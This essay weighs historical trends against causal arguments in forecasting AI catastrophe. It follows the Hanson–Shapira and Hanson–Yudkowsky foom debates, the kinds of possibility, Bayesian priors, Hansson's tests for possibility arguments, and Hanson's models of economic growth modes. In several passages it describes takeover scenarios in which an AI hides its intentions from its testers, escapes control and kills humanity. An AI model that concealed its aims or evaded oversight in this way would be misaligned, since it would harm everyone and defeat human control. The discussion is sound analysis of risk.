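# Possibility, historical trends and causal arguments in forecasting AI catastrophe

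## The dispute between Hanson and his critics

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) has never caused a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction, so forecasters have no past case to guide them and argue from two other kinds of evidence. *Trend reasoning* assumes that a pattern in past data or in similar past cases will continue. For example, a forecaster might reason that inventions have so far spread through the economy without any one inventor overpowering everyone else, so the next invention will probably spread the same way. A *causal argument*, which some writers call mechanistic, predicts an outcome by working through, step by step, how the things involved work. For example, a machine able to improve its own design could use each improvement to find the next, so it might pull away from its rivals quickly. The two kinds of evidence often support different forecasts about AI catastrophe,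 though they roughly agree on many other subjects. When they differ, forecasters have to decide how much weight to give a long record against an explanation of why it will break, and how good that explanation has to be.

The economist Robin Hanson and his critics have argued about this since at least 2005. They put it most sharply in March 2023.

### The exchange of March 2023

About three months after ChatGPT's public release, many people were writing that its makers had been reckless because such a system might have killed everyone. Hanson answered them in a blog post, *AI Risk, Again* (2023). He teaches at George Mason University, and his university page lists nine years as a research programmer at Lockheed and NASA.

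Hanson starts by expecting past patterns to continue. Ventures and innovations have consistently been small compared with the world economy, and he sees no strong reason for that to change. Extrapolating from the long record of economic growth, he thinks that some time in the next few centuries the world economy will probably shift to far faster growth over roughly a decade, most likely because of AI. He also expects AI ventures to be hard to control, in the way that firms are hard for their owners to control today. Leaders of organisations take what economists call rents, gains that come at the expense of owners, suppliers and customers, and competition keeps those rents tolerable. Hanson thinks humans would still have a rich and growing future if AI doubled or quadrupled these rents. He expects that a venture would occasionally suffer something like a coup, but that each venture would be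 a small part of the economy.

Hanson's critics have a different scenario in mind, called *foom*. As Hanson describes it, one small AI venture stumbles on a single extremely potent innovation, and its system rapidly goes from having almost no power to having more than the rest of the world combined, including all other AIs. The system had passed its tests and served its owners well, but after this growth its behaviour has almost nothing to do with their goals. Nobody stops it, either because everything happens too fast or because the system had been hiding its intentions, and humanity may die out. Hanson says this scenario rests on several separate assumptions, including that the venture can keep its innovation from rivals the whole time.

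Hanson then grants that this is "a logically possible scenario, not excluded by what we know", but he is disappointed that so many people give it a high *credence* (the degree of belief a person has in a claim, expressed as a probability) "given how crazy far it seems from our prior experience". These positions are consistent, because an event that nothing we know excludes should have a probability above zero, and Hanson objects to how far above zero people go. He concedes that the arrival of humans, of farming and of industry may each have come from one underlying innovation. But he argues that those were the three biggest innovations in human history, and that each time large parts of the existing world took off together and no tiny part suddenly exterminated the rest.

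Hanson adds that a transition lasting a decade would leave plenty of time for ordinary software testing to catch a system going wrong. But the decade is itself extrapolated from past trends, so this argument gives no further reassurance to a reader who doubts that AI will follow them.

Liron Shapira, who hosts the podcast *Doom Debates* and describes himself as a longtime member of the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's camp on AI risk, replied within days in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* (2023). He argues that "the most reliably reality-binding kind of reasoning is mechanistic", meaning that we predict what things will do by deduction from known rules and causal models of those things. He sees the trend in Hanson's growth figures but says he can't see what rule of inference allows anyone to extend it, or when that rule applies. He uses the example of a huge nuclear bomb dropped on New York to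 show that growth trends can be irrelevant. He also rejects the idea that science rests on the future resembling the past. In his view, science advances by finding models that explain more observations with less information, and the resemblance between observations doesn't directly affect how probable a model is.

That picture leaves open what a forecaster should do without a model good enough to deduce anything from, and Hanson more or less thinks we have no such model of AI. Shapira thinks we do, at least in outline. He believes that somewhere near human-level intelligence there is a threshold past which AI improves itself rapidly and uncontrollably, and he compares the present to a spaceship nearing the edge of a black hole. So when Hanson points to earlier fears about automation that did not come true, Shapira replies that the performance of weaker machines has no bearing on his main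 concern. If he is right about the threshold, that follows. But it also means that years without a catastrophe before the threshold could never count against him, so his case depends entirely on the argument for the threshold.

Shapira also responds briefly to some of the assumptions Hanson had listed. On whether the venture would have to keep its innovation from competitors, he replies that a superintelligence could build its own economy from scratch. He also argues that the powers of such a large system would far outweigh any trouble it had coordinating its own parts.

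In his comments under the post, collected on the forum LessWrong in *All of RobinHanson's Comments + Replies*, Hanson pointed out a weakness in these answers. He wrote that Shapira kept invoking a single dominant and extremely intelligent AI, but such an AI exists only after one system has pulled far ahead of all the others, so its intelligence can't explain why its owners failed to notice and control its early growth. This objection seems right as far as it goes, but a commenter called RobertM gave a better answer than Shapira had. He argued that no superintelligence is needed at that stage, because developers had no good way to measure a model's dangerous qualities during training and no mechanism to halt training when a limit was crossed. This is a causal claim about how AI companies work that people can check.

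Shapira then compared new AI capabilities to steps of unknown size towards a runaway reaction, and said he didn't see why there should be more than a 90% chance of events moving at a survivable pace. Hanson replied that Shapira called his use of historical trends arbitrary but offered no other basis for estimating rates and appealed only to uncertainty. He added that the scenario needs several assumptions, each unlikely to begin with, and that if the only argument anyone can give for them is that they are logically possible, "it gets hard to take that seriously".

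Shapira answered that he was not arguing from mere possibility. He believes that some possible AI designs can easily plan their way to almost any state of the world, that these designs are fairly simple, and that there is no reason to expect the path to the first of them to be long. He concluded that first-principles computer science can put constraints on an unprecedented future where historical trends can't. Only the third belief bears on speed, and he expressed it by asking why the path should be long. Hanson could fairly say that this is another appeal to uncertainty.

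### Inside views, outside views and the debate of 2008

Much of the argument uses terms from psychology. A forecaster who takes the *inside view* predicts from the details of the case, and one who takes the *outside view* predicts from the record of similar cases. The EA Forum's *Inside vs. outside view* illustrates this with an example from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo. To predict how long a team will take to write a school curriculum, a forecaster can study the team and its plan or look up how long earlier teams took. Those earlier teams are the *reference class*, the set of past cases that the forecaster treats as similar to the present one. The *base rate* is how often an outcome occurred within that class, such as the share of teams that never finished. The outside view tends to do well with projects like this because people who plan from the inside view are usually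 too optimistic.

Trend reasoning closely resembles the outside view, and causal argument the inside view. Both distinctions raise the problem of deciding which past cases count as similar. In October 2005, on a mailing list for future-technology enthusiasts, Hanson, in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, asked whether people overestimate technical change because they imagine the particular process that will produce an innovation instead of looking at how long similar innovations have taken. Yudkowsky (2005) replied that AI has no outside view at all. He said an outside view requires past cases that are close to repeated independent draws from one source, and that analogies picked by someone who already has a conclusion in mind are no substitute.

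Hanson proposed estimating a base rate for unprecedented events by taking all the events that people had predicted while insisting that nothing like them had ever happened, and counting what fraction came true. Yudkowsky thought this class was rigged, because Hanson chose it with a fair idea of what he would find. He also thought the choice was arbitrary, since Hanson could just as well have used predictions made by people whose name ends in N. Neither man had done the count. No list of such predictions existed, so whoever compiled one would have to decide case by case what belonged.

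Three years later, Hanson and Yudkowsky debated the question at length on the blog Overcoming Bias, mostly in November and December 2008 according to Haggstrom (2013). The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky worked, published the posts as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). In Hanson's summary, both thought that machine intelligence would more likely than not arrive within a century, that its impact and risk would be almost without precedent, and that long-term trends are suggestive of future events "but not strongly so". They disagreed most about the chance that a single hand-coded AI would go, suddenly and without warning, from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put it below 1% and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10%. Yudkowsky argued that once the causes behind a trend change, the best anyone can do is to picture the new causes and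 draw loose, qualitative conclusions from them. Hanson answered that his own concepts came from the study of economic growth, where many researchers had tried them on many different events, whereas Yudkowsky had worked his out for himself. When Yudkowsky asked how surprised he would be if the historical series of growth rates failed to continue, Hanson gave that a probability of between a quarter and a half. He therefore accepted that the trend might break, but thought it very unlikely that a single AI would break it by suddenly becoming overwhelmingly powerful.

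When Hanson and Shapira debated in 2024, Shapira said that he put the probability of AI doom at roughly 50% and that Hanson put it below 1%.

Hanson and his critics both use historical trends and causal arguments, but they disagree about which should take precedence when the two conflict. In *Foom Debate, Again*, a later restatement of his position, Hanson denies that any hidden law forces the next great economic transition to resemble the last three. He claims only that they give "a useful if weak data-driven prior", a starting estimate that further evidence should then move. He also makes causal arguments. A passage from his book *The Age of Em*, which Luke Muehlhauser reproduces, compares the foom scenario to the plot of a super-villain comic and then gives reasons against it. One is that in sixty years of AI research, the high-level architecture of a system has made only a modest difference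 to its performance. Yudkowsky, one of his critics, relies heavily on history, chiefly the origin of life and the evolution of the human brain.

### Three questions

In the exchanges above, Hanson and his critics mix three questions: what to believe given that a catastrophe is possible, what would justify a forecast that departs from a historical trend, and what to do while unsure. A person can agree with Hanson on any one of these and disagree with him on the others.

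Hanson opened the 2008 debate with a post about an imaginary firm called UberTool, which has found a set of tools that can improve one another. It plans to improve them repeatedly in secret until its costs are low enough for it to emerge and dominate most industries. The potential gain is so large that a venture capitalist might invest on even a very tiny probability of success. Hanson asked what would convince the investor that the firm had even that tiny chance. The investor can infer almost nothing about the odds from the fact that the plan contains no contradiction. Hanson's nearest real case was Douglas Engelbart, whose team set out in the 1960s to build computer tools that would help it build better ones, and publicly demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and his team displaced nobody.

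A reader who accepts all this may still think that AI will break the old pattern. Shapira and Hanson differ on what evidence would show that. Shapira wants a causal model and would accept one that contradicts the historical record. Hanson wants more than a new cause. In *Foom Debate, Again* he grants that an AI's ability to redesign its own mind would be a new factor. But he argues that dozens of factors have come and gone over the last few million years, while growth has risen suddenly and lastingly only three times, so one more new factor is unlikely to cause another such rise unless there is some special reason to expect this one to. Yudkowsky would say that he has such a reason, and evidence could at least bear on that disagreement.

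Hanson also objects to what worriers want to do about the risk. He complains that they use "a Pascal's wager sort of calculus", in which any tiny risk of extinction would justify large cuts in AI progress. The phrase refers to Blaise Pascal's argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward justifies betting on God. Hanson's objection to the cuts doesn't depend much on how small the risk is. He fears that regulation driven by fear would stop progress rather than slow it, as he thinks it did with nuclear power, and he doubts that anyone can learn much about controlling future systems before concrete versions exist. In another of his LessWrong comments, he makes the same point about money. Even if AI might arrive within decades, he argues, spending on the problem now makes sense only if it does more good than investing the money and spending more later. Someone who put the risk at 10%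 could accept all these arguments, while someone who put it at 1% could want strict controls immediately because nobody recovers from extinction.

Shapira replied sharply to the Pascal remark. He wrote that people worried about AI usually put the chance of a near-term existential catastrophe at 5% or more, and he recalled a survey in which more than a third of people working in the field did the same. A 5% risk is large enough to take seriously without Pascal-style reasoning about tiny probabilities, and people ordinarily insure against much smaller risks.

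Few people who worry about AI catastrophe say they rely on possibility alone, so Hanson's description of them is itself in dispute. Shapira appeals to computer science. Yudkowsky's long 2013 technical report, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, makes a causal argument about how much further intelligence a mind might gain by reinvesting what it has, and includes a section on the minimal conditions that would set off an explosion. In the 2023 thread, the commenter Peter McCluskey identified the report as the main place where Yudkowsky tries to do more than prefer his own model to other people's reference classes. McCluskey still thought the report mistaken, arguing that later books on human evolution had undermined its most interesting evidence, since they credit human success mainly to the way people pass on knowledge and not to some new algorithm in the brain.

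Hanson has known for years that such arguments exist. In 2008 he called the existing accounts of a sudden takeoff "pretty hand-wavy" compared with the detail that growth economists usually work out, and asked Yudkowsky to name the best one so that he could criticise it. His remark about logical possibility is best read as a similar criticism of the causal arguments, that without their unsupported steps they show little more than that the event is possible.

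## What follows from a catastrophe being possible

Robin Hanson granted that the foom scenario is possible but denied that this makes it likely. How much he granted depends on what "possible" means. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Modality* explains claims of possibility as claims about how things could be given some constraint, such as the rules of logic, the laws of nature or what people know.

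### Logical, physical and epistemic possibility

An event is *logically possible* if a description of it contains no contradiction. For example, it is logically possible for an AI system to send instructions to its copies faster than light, even though this would violate the laws of physics as we know them.

Something is *physically possible* if the laws of nature allow it, even if nobody has the money, skill or wish to build it. A solid gold ball a kilometre wide is physically possible, though nobody expects to find one. As far as anyone knows, so is an AI system that runs on computers made from all the silicon in the Moon.

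An event is *epistemically possible* for a person if nothing that person knows excludes it. For someone outside the AI companies, it is epistemically possible that one of them has already trained a model that hides its aims from its testers. Either a company has done this or none has, and an employee with better evidence might know which. Epistemic possibility therefore varies from person to person and changes as people learn.

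People can also be unable to rule out something that is physically impossible. In *The Epistemology of Technological Risk*, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2005) recalls a 1969 letter in *Nature* that warned against making polywater, a supposed new form of water that might replace all ordinary water and end life on Earth. Many readers could not have ruled that out, but researchers soon showed that polywater doesn't exist.

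Robin Hanson called foom both logically possible and "not excluded by what we know". The latter, epistemic possibility, is a stronger claim, because what we know includes a good deal of physics. But it doesn't establish that nature allows foom, since there may be some undiscovered limit on how far a single innovation can improve a machine. Gregor Betz (2016), in *Accounting for Possibilities in Decision Making*, argues that anyone who calls an event really possible claims both that our knowledge doesn't exclude it and that our knowledge includes everything anyone could know about it. Nobody would make the second claim about advanced AI.

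So Hanson conceded less than he may seem to have. The less people know about a subject, the more outcomes they are unable to rule out. In 2023, people knew too little to rule out an AI system seizing the world and killing everyone, or seizing it and governing it well.

### Why the credence is above zero, and why no size follows

If a catastrophe is epistemically possible, a forecaster's credence in it should be above zero. The statistician Dennis Lindley called this Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell's plea to the Church of Scotland in 1650 to think it possible that they might be mistaken. Under the rule, a forecaster should assign probability 0 only to logical falsehoods and probability 1 only to logical truths.

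The reason lies in how evidence changes a credence. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of a hypothesis H after seeing evidence E is

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E).

If P(H) starts at zero, the right-hand side is zero whatever the evidence, so a person who starts there can never learn that she was wrong. Lindley's example was the idea that the Moon is made of green cheese. Suppose she gives it one chance in a million, and then astronauts bring back samples of cheese. Suppose also that such samples are a hundred million times likelier if the Moon is cheese than if it isn't. Her odds go from 1 to 1,000,000 against to 100 to 1 in favour, and she ends up about 99% sure. Had she started at zero, the samples would have left her unmoved. (Mathematicians allow exceptions where the outcomes are infinitely many, such as a dart landing on one exact point, but the AI dispute doesn't turn on those.)

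The rule keeps a forecaster able to learn, but it doesn't help her choose a number, since credences of one in a billion and 90% both satisfy it. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (Häggström, 2021) illustrates both the rule's use and its limits. Häggström defends an argument that superintelligent AI poses an existential risk, then considers assumptions about objective morality that would undermine it. He can't be certain that those assumptions hold, so he gives them a probability strictly between zero and one. They therefore lower the risk without removing it. He concludes that the argument stands, because by "risk" he means any nonzero probability of the bad outcome.

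The argument is valid, but someone who put the risk at one in a trillion could accept every step. Häggström seems aware of this. In a footnote, he says he is wary of calling the probability of an AI catastrophe "nonzero" without saying more, because people tend to hear "very small". His own estimate for the next hundred years is around 10%. He could not have derived that figure from the rule, so he refers readers to a book for his reasons.

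Under the *principle of indifference*, a person who has no evidence favouring any of several options should give them all the same credence. This can produce a large probability of doom from ignorance alone, but the number depends on how the options are listed. If the options are that advanced AI kills everyone and that it doesn't, the probability of doom is 1/2. If they are that AI kills everyone, AI makes people rich and safe, AI changes much less than people expect, or people stop building it, the probability is 1/4. If the list has four different ways for AI to kill everyone and a fifth option covering all the good outcomes, it is 4/5. In general, if k of the n options are catastrophes, the probability is k/n, so a person can reach almost any fraction by rewriting the list, and the bare possibility of doom gives no reason to prefer one list to another.

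Replacing the list with a measured quantity doesn't help, because the same knowledge can give different probabilities depending on the scale used. Suppose a forecaster knows only that AI's rise to dominance will take between 1 and 1,000 days, and wants to know how likely it is to take less than 100. If she spreads her credence evenly over the number of days, the answer is about 10%. If she spreads it evenly over orders of magnitude, giving equal credence to 1 to 10 days, 10 to 100 days and 100 to 1,000 days, the answer is 67%. If she spreads it evenly over speed, measured as the share of the rise completed per day, the answer is about 99%.

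The principle does work for dice, but we have inspected dice and know that their faces are alike. Some philosophers still defend neutral starting probabilities for cases with no data, though Betz writes that most Bayesian statisticians seem to have given up on finding any that don't depend on who chooses them.

Shapira's doubt that the chance of a survivable pace exceeds 90% has a similar weakness, because a forecaster who says 60% needs a reason as much as one who says 90%. The same goes for anyone on Hanson's side who assigns foom a tiny probability because it is only one of a great many stories.

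### Mere possibility arguments

Most people who point to a possibility are arguing about what to do. In *Great Uncertainty About Small Things*, a paper on the debate over nanotechnology, Sven Ove Hansson (2005) calls this kind of reasoning a *mere possibility argument*, meaning one that draws its conclusion only from the fact that an action may lead to certain consequences. In the negative form, A can lead to B, and B should not happen, so nobody should do A. The positive form differs only in that B should happen, so people should do A. Critics of nanotechnology talked of implants that control behaviour, and enthusiasts talked of devices that clear arteries. Nobody knew whether either could be built, so risk analysts had no probabilities to work with.

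Hansson doesn't think such arguments are always bad. He imagines a visitor to an arms factory who puts a newly finished pistol to his head and is about to pull the trigger for fun. Someone tells him not to, because it might be loaded. Nobody has any reason to think it is, but he should still listen. Hansson contrasts this with a proposal to stop research on tiny devices that carry drugs to an organ, because they may turn out to be toxic after years of use. That argument is much less persuasive, since the devices might also cure diseases better than existing treatments do. The man with the pistol loses nothing by putting it down, but people deciding whether to slow AI might lose a lot whichever choice they make, so their case is closer to that of the drug carriers.

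There is no end to such arguments, because almost any action could start a social conflict that ends in war. Hansson warns that this leads people to reason only from possibilities somebody has already raised, or to notice only those that suit the view they already hold. In *Neuroethics for Fantasyland or for the Clinic?* (2020), Hansson adds that the danger of a one-sided selection is greatest when wealthy or passionate groups have organised on only one side of a question. The AI debate has wealthy groups on one side and passionate ones on both, which may bring out more of the possibilities.

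Defenders of a mere possibility argument often respond to criticism by replacing the possibility with a probability. In Hansson's example, a smoker is told that cigarettes can kill him and answers that eggs, meat and milk can apparently kill him too. His friend then says scientists have shown that about half of smokers die prematurely. Shapira similarly answered the complaint about Pascal's wager with a figure of 5%. But the friend's figure was based on counted deaths, while Shapira's reported credences, which are only as good as the arguments behind them.

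### Hansson's five steps, applied to AI

For decisions where nobody can supply a probability, Hansson proposes a test in five steps. The person deciding

1. looks for possibilities that point the other way,
2. examines all of them scientifically, which may refute some and make others more definite,
3. applies two symmetry tests,
4. weighs how serious the surviving possibilities are, and
5. judges each option by imagining how it would look in retrospect.

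He was writing about other technologies, but his test suits the dispute over AI well. According to the *foom argument*, pressing ahead with AI can lead to one system escaping control and killing everyone, so the world should slow down. According to the *rescue argument*, slowing AI can leave humanity without the help it needs to survive some other disaster, such as an engineered pandemic or a large asteroid, so the world should press ahead. As stated, both are mere possibility arguments.

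More such possibilities are easy to find. A slowdown might give researchers time to find a flaw that would have killed everyone. It might also hand the lead to a less careful developer. Robin Hanson worries about how much centralised control a slowdown would take, and such control could outlast its purpose and become a tyranny. Faster AI might cause the pandemic that it is supposed to stop in the rescue argument. Anyone who began with only the foom story, or only the rescue story, now has at least five more to consider, some supporting a slowdown and others counting against it.

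Scientists can examine and dismiss many frightening possibilities, and Hansson gives several examples. Physicists have sometimes feared that a new particle accelerator might create a form of matter that swallows every atom of the Earth. They dismissed the fear because particles from space with the same or higher energies hit the planet all the time. Hansson also says that researchers cannot prove that the MMR vaccine (against measles, mumps and rubella) never causes autism, but they can compare vaccinated with unvaccinated people and look for a plausible mechanism. They found no difference between the groups, and nobody has a plausible mechanism. Without one, the vaccine is no more suspect than skipping ropes or strawberry ice cream, and it is just as possible that the vaccine protects against autism.

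There is no natural experiment for foom like the particles from space, because no superintelligent machine has ever come near us and left us unharmed. Nor can anyone compare worlds that built one with worlds that didn't. The argument for foom therefore has to rest on a mechanism. People who worry about foom have more to offer here than the opponents of the vaccine, because they can point to self-improvement. Hanson hasn't refuted that account, and researchers can test parts of the foom scenario, such as whether a model can hide its aims from the people testing it.

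The rescue argument also survives, but it has to be more specific. The case is weak for an asteroid, since NASA shifted the orbit of a small one in 2022 without superintelligence, by flying a spacecraft into it. The case is stronger for a pandemic, because pandemics have happened many times and AI could plausibly shorten the search for a vaccine. But no past pandemic killed everyone, and the argument also requires that delaying AI make the difference between survival and extinction, which has as little historical precedent as foom.

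The symmetry tests therefore apply to both stories. Hansson calls one of these tests the *test of alternative effects*. A mere possibility argument against an action fails this test if the same action could also have an opposite effect that is no less plausible and at least as important. Two effects count as equally plausible if nobody can tell which is more plausible, so the test needs no probabilities. One of his examples is a warning that armies could use insect-sized flying robots to attack. Someone can reply that states could also use them to gather intelligence, and that better intelligence may prevent wars. If the first speaker answers that terrorists could use the robots too, the second can say that the robots would make it harder for terrorists to hide. Hansson leaves this example unresolved. He values the test because it forces people to analyse their own argument.

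Pressing ahead with AI might kill everyone, and it might also save everyone from some other disaster. If nobody can say which is more plausible, the foom argument fails the test, but only if that other disaster would be equally terrible. A vaccine that saves ten million lives doesn't balance the loss of everyone. A defender of AI who wants a tie therefore has to claim that AI might prevent an extinction, which is much harder to make definite than a claim about ordinary pandemics. Even then, a tie only cancels the argument for slowing down, and Hansson notes that when the two effects matter equally, the test doesn't show that anyone should do the opposite. The rescue argument also fails the test, because a slowdown that might forgo a rescue might also prevent foom.

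The *test of alternative causes* separates the two arguments more clearly. An argument against an action fails this test if the bad outcome, or one just as bad, is at least as plausible without the action. Hansson applies it to the complaint that nanotechnology will widen the gap between rich and poor countries. Any useful new technology might do that, including whatever people would fund instead, so the complaint gives no reason to avoid nanotechnology in particular. He treats the hope that nanotechnology will make desalination cheap the same way. Nobody knew which technology would do that, so the hope supported research in general rather than nanotechnology in particular.

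Foom can't happen without AI, so the foom argument is a strong case for nobody building advanced AI. But few people who call for a slowdown can bring that about. If one company or country stops, another may stumble on the dangerous innovation, and foom may be about as plausible as before. If the whole world slows down and later resumes, the danger may only be postponed, unless people use the delay to make the systems safer. The foom argument is therefore weaker as a case for a temporary worldwide slowdown, and weakest as a case for one laboratory to stop.

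The rescue argument is weaker, for the same reason as the hope about desalination. Until someone names the disaster and outlines what AI would do about it, the rescue might equally come from better vaccines, telescopes or government. The best reply supporters of AI have at this step, and a fair one, is that AI is a general tool that could speed up all of those. But the rescue argument then depends on how much AI speeds up the particular work that matters, and its proponents would have to show that.

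Betz calls symmetry arguments like these "weak and preliminary", because fuller reasoning about all the effects of each option will replace them. That seems right, since these arguments consider one effect at a time, and an option that looks worse on the first pair of effects may look better on the next.

Hansson uses three features of an action, besides any asymmetry between doing it and not doing it, to decide when even unknown dangers deserve attention. They are novelty, since unknown dangers come mainly from untested things; effects without limits in space and time; and interference with complex systems in balance, which may not recover. Releasing a new species of earthworm that would replace the common one has all three features, so people could reasonably refuse to do it even after answering every specific worry. Building a second bridge between Sweden and Denmark has none of them,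 even though some chain of events might conceivably lead from the bridge to a nuclear war.

A machine more capable than all of humanity looks new, unlimited in its effects and disruptive of nearly every system people depend on. Its novelty is open to dispute. Robin Hanson says that large organisations are already "in effect 'super-intelligences'" compared with individual people, and that we mostly keep them under control. If he is right, organisations are a precedent for AI, as particles from space are for accelerators. The comparison is much looser, though, because particles from space match those in an accelerator in energy, the property that matters, while organisations consist of people, who sleep, quit, talk to journalists and would die in a catastrophe along with everyone else.

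Slowing AI scores lower on novelty because it prolongs conditions people have already lived under, although a worldwide halt to a major technology would itself be new. An extinction that AI could have prevented would be just as permanent as one that AI caused, but a slowdown is temporary if people can lift it. Past precautions give some reason to doubt that they would. Hansson reports that in the early 1980s countries banned men who have sex with men from ever giving blood, to keep HIV out of transfusions. Better blood tests later made a lifelong ban unnecessary, but many countries still had one in 2020. Biologists, however, paused some experiments with recombinant DNA in July 1974, agreed on safeguards the following February and resumed work. Hanson's fear of a permanent stop is therefore reasonable, but such a stop is not certain. The possible effects on complex systems are a reason to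 avoid sudden moves in either direction. Hansson suggests as much when he says that the fragility of economies favours piecemeal over drastic reform. On balance, this step favours taking foom more seriously than the lost rescue, mainly because foom is more novel.

The last step is *hypothetical retrospection*. The decision-maker imagines looking back from a later point on each path the future might take, and asks whether her decision was defensible. She judges it by the values and knowledge she had when she made it, so this differs from guessing what she will regret. A factory owner who buys an expensive fire alarm for a temporary building can still defend the purchase if the alarm never goes off. For each option, the decision-maker looks for the path on which it would be hardest to defend. If every option is indefensible on some path, she chooses the one that is least indefensible on its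 hardest path to defend.

Pressing ahead at full speed would be hardest to defend if a system escaped control after people had described that failure and the developers had taken no precautions. Saying that earlier innovations had all been small would sound like a weak excuse. A worldwide halt would be hardest to defend if a pandemic then killed everyone while a nearly finished system that could have designed the cure sat switched off, and it would sound just as weak to say that the system might have been dangerous. Nobody would be alive to judge either decision afterwards, but that doesn't matter because the person deciding has to judge it now.

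A middle course is easier to defend on both paths. Developers could continue, test for the particular failures people have described, keep the means to stop, and exempt work on vaccines from any slowdown. These precautions are like buying the fire alarm. Hanson would object that it is too early for them, just as people in 1500 could have done little to work out how to control twentieth-century weapons and organisations. That objection weakens somewhat as AI systems become more like the ones people fear.

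Hypothetical retrospection doesn't favor either full-speed AI development or a worldwide halt, because each could lead to an outcome that makes it look indefensible. To choose between them, someone would have to judge which of those outcomes was more likely given what people knew at the time, and knowing only that an outcome is possible isn't enough to judge that.

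## The economic growth record behind Hanson's forecast

Robin Hanson bases his views about which AI futures are likely on a record of economic growth that goes back two million years. The record points to an enormous acceleration, though people often take a forecast from past trends to mean that little will change. If the trend holds, the world economy, which now doubles every fifteen to twenty years, will one day double every few months or weeks. Hanson finds this acceleration plausible but doubts that one small project could produce all of that growth.

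The growth figures are direct evidence only about speed. They are world totals, so they would look the same whether one company made all the new output or a million companies did. To argue that the growth won't come from a lone AI project, Hanson has to add claims about how growth spread in the past.

### Fitting curves to two million years of output

*World product* is the value of everything the world produces in a year. Nobody measured it before the last century or two, so the economic historian Brad De Long estimated it for earlier times from population. Most people then lived close to subsistence, so output grew roughly in step with their numbers. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, took De Long's series and replaced its oldest figures with two newer population estimates, about 10,000 people in 2,000,000 B.C. and about half a million in 750,000 B.C.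 The resulting series had 54 data points. Hanson revised the paper several times and some of the numbers changed a good deal, so the figures here are from the May 2000 revision unless otherwise stated.

Hanson's two replacements are the only data points earlier than 10,000 B.C., so the record for nearly the whole hunting era depends on them. Both lie close to a line of steady doubling, but the geneticists who made the oldest estimate said only that they could not reject steady exponential growth, which is a weaker claim than having found it.

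Hanson divides history into a few *growth modes*, long periods in which the world economy doubles at a roughly constant interval. His simplest model adds up several exponential curves. Each starts smaller than the last but grows faster, so each in turn comes to dominate the total. With four curves, doubling every 230,000, 860, 58 and 15 years, he got an average error of 1.8%. Three of them seem to correspond to hunting, farming and industry. He had trouble matching the 58-year curve to an era, and it seemed necessary only because farming gave way to industry more gradually than a simple sum allows.

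He therefore combined the curves with a formula that economists call constant elasticity of substitution, or CES. If x is the output of the old mode and y the output of the new one, the total is

C = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a).

When a is 1, this is ordinary addition. For any positive a, the growth rate of the total is a weighted average of the two modes' growth rates, with a weight of y^a / (x^a + y^a) on the new mode. The larger a is, the more sharply this weight rises as y overtakes x. Hanson's best fit has a = 2.4 for the arrival of farming and a = 0.094 for industry. The new mode's weight is one half when y equals x. For farming, it reaches nine tenths when y is about 2.5 times x, but for industry, y has to be about 14 billion times x. At the fitted rates, industry takes more than two centuries to get from one half to nine tenths.

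Hanson thinks the difference makes sense because farmers and hunters competed for the same land and labour, so one way of life replaced the other. By contrast, better farming freed workers for industry, and industry supplied farmers with better tools.

Hanson prefers the CES version, which needs only three curves and has an average error of 1.7%. He lists the growth of animal brains alongside the economic modes for comparison, although the doublings in that row are of the largest animal's brain, not of output.

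| Growth mode | Doubling time | When it became the largest | Halvings of the doubling time since the previous mode | Doublings during the mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | 550 million B.C. | unknown | about 16 |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million B.C. | 7.3 | 8.9 |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 B.C. | 7.9 | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | A.D. 2020 | 7.2 | more than 9.2 |

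Hanson estimated a doubling time of 6.3 years for industry, though the economy was doubling about every 15 years when he wrote. He attributed the difference to a long transition that was still halfway complete, with the old mode lowering the average growth rate.

### What the series predicts

Each new mode halved the doubling time between seven and eight times. If the next one does the same, the doubling time would fall from 6.3 years, or about 2,300 days, to between 10 and 16 days. The longer figure comes from 7.2 halvings, which divide the doubling time by about 147, and the shorter from 7.9 halvings, which divide it by about 239. Even at the slower rate, the economy would become about seven million times larger in a year.

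In Hanson's example of how such a change might begin, it becomes noticeable in 2041, when growth runs 6% above its previous rate (a rise from, say, 4% a year to 4.24%). By 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than it did between two million B.C. and 2040. He calls these suggestions fantastic, but points out that an accurate forecast of farming or industry would have sounded just as fantastic beforehand. He also expects growth this fast to hit physical limits within a few decades at most.

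This trend doesn't support the argument that AI will be just another product. In *Economics Of The Singularity* (2008), an article for the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, Hanson explains why he expects intelligent machines to cause very rapid growth. About two thirds of income in rich countries goes directly to wages, so human time is the scarcest thing in the economy, and a machine that could do most mental work would relieve that shortage everywhere at once. Factories could also make these machines much faster than parents and schools can produce workers. He thinks this would be enough to speed up growth that much even if the machines never became smarter than people.

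Hanson's forecast has changed over the years. In *Long-Run Growth Trends* (1998), the mailing-list post announcing the first version of the work, he gave a doubling time of between one month and four years, starting within about fifty years. In the abstract of a later version of the paper, he writes that the record "weakly suggests" a doubling time of "days, not years". In the IEEE Spectrum article he gives a range of a week to a month. That range seems too short for its own inputs, because dividing the observed 15 years by his expected speed-up of 60 to 250 times gives three weeks to three months. By 2023 he was forecasting a doubling every few months or faster.

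These changes matter little for the dispute over AI, since an economy that doubled every three months would still be transformative. But they show that the two-week figure depends heavily on the choice of formula. With the simple sum of four curves, Hanson got next doubling times of 0.05, 0.1, 1 and 4 years, because the doubling time in that version halved 7.2, 8.1, 3.9 and 1.9 times between modes. The number of halvings is consistently about seven only when the 58-year curve is removed.

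### How the model has done

Hanson tested the model against history by refitting it to data up to 1900 and using it to predict how much world product would grow by 2000. The sum of four curves gave a factor of 35, and the true figure was 37. That is impressive, though he had chosen this kind of model already knowing how the twentieth century went. His preferred CES version gave a factor of only 22, mainly because it put the changeover to industry in about 2060 instead of 2020. It still found almost the same doubling time for industry, 6.4 years. Hanson concluded that the method estimates growth rates better than dates.

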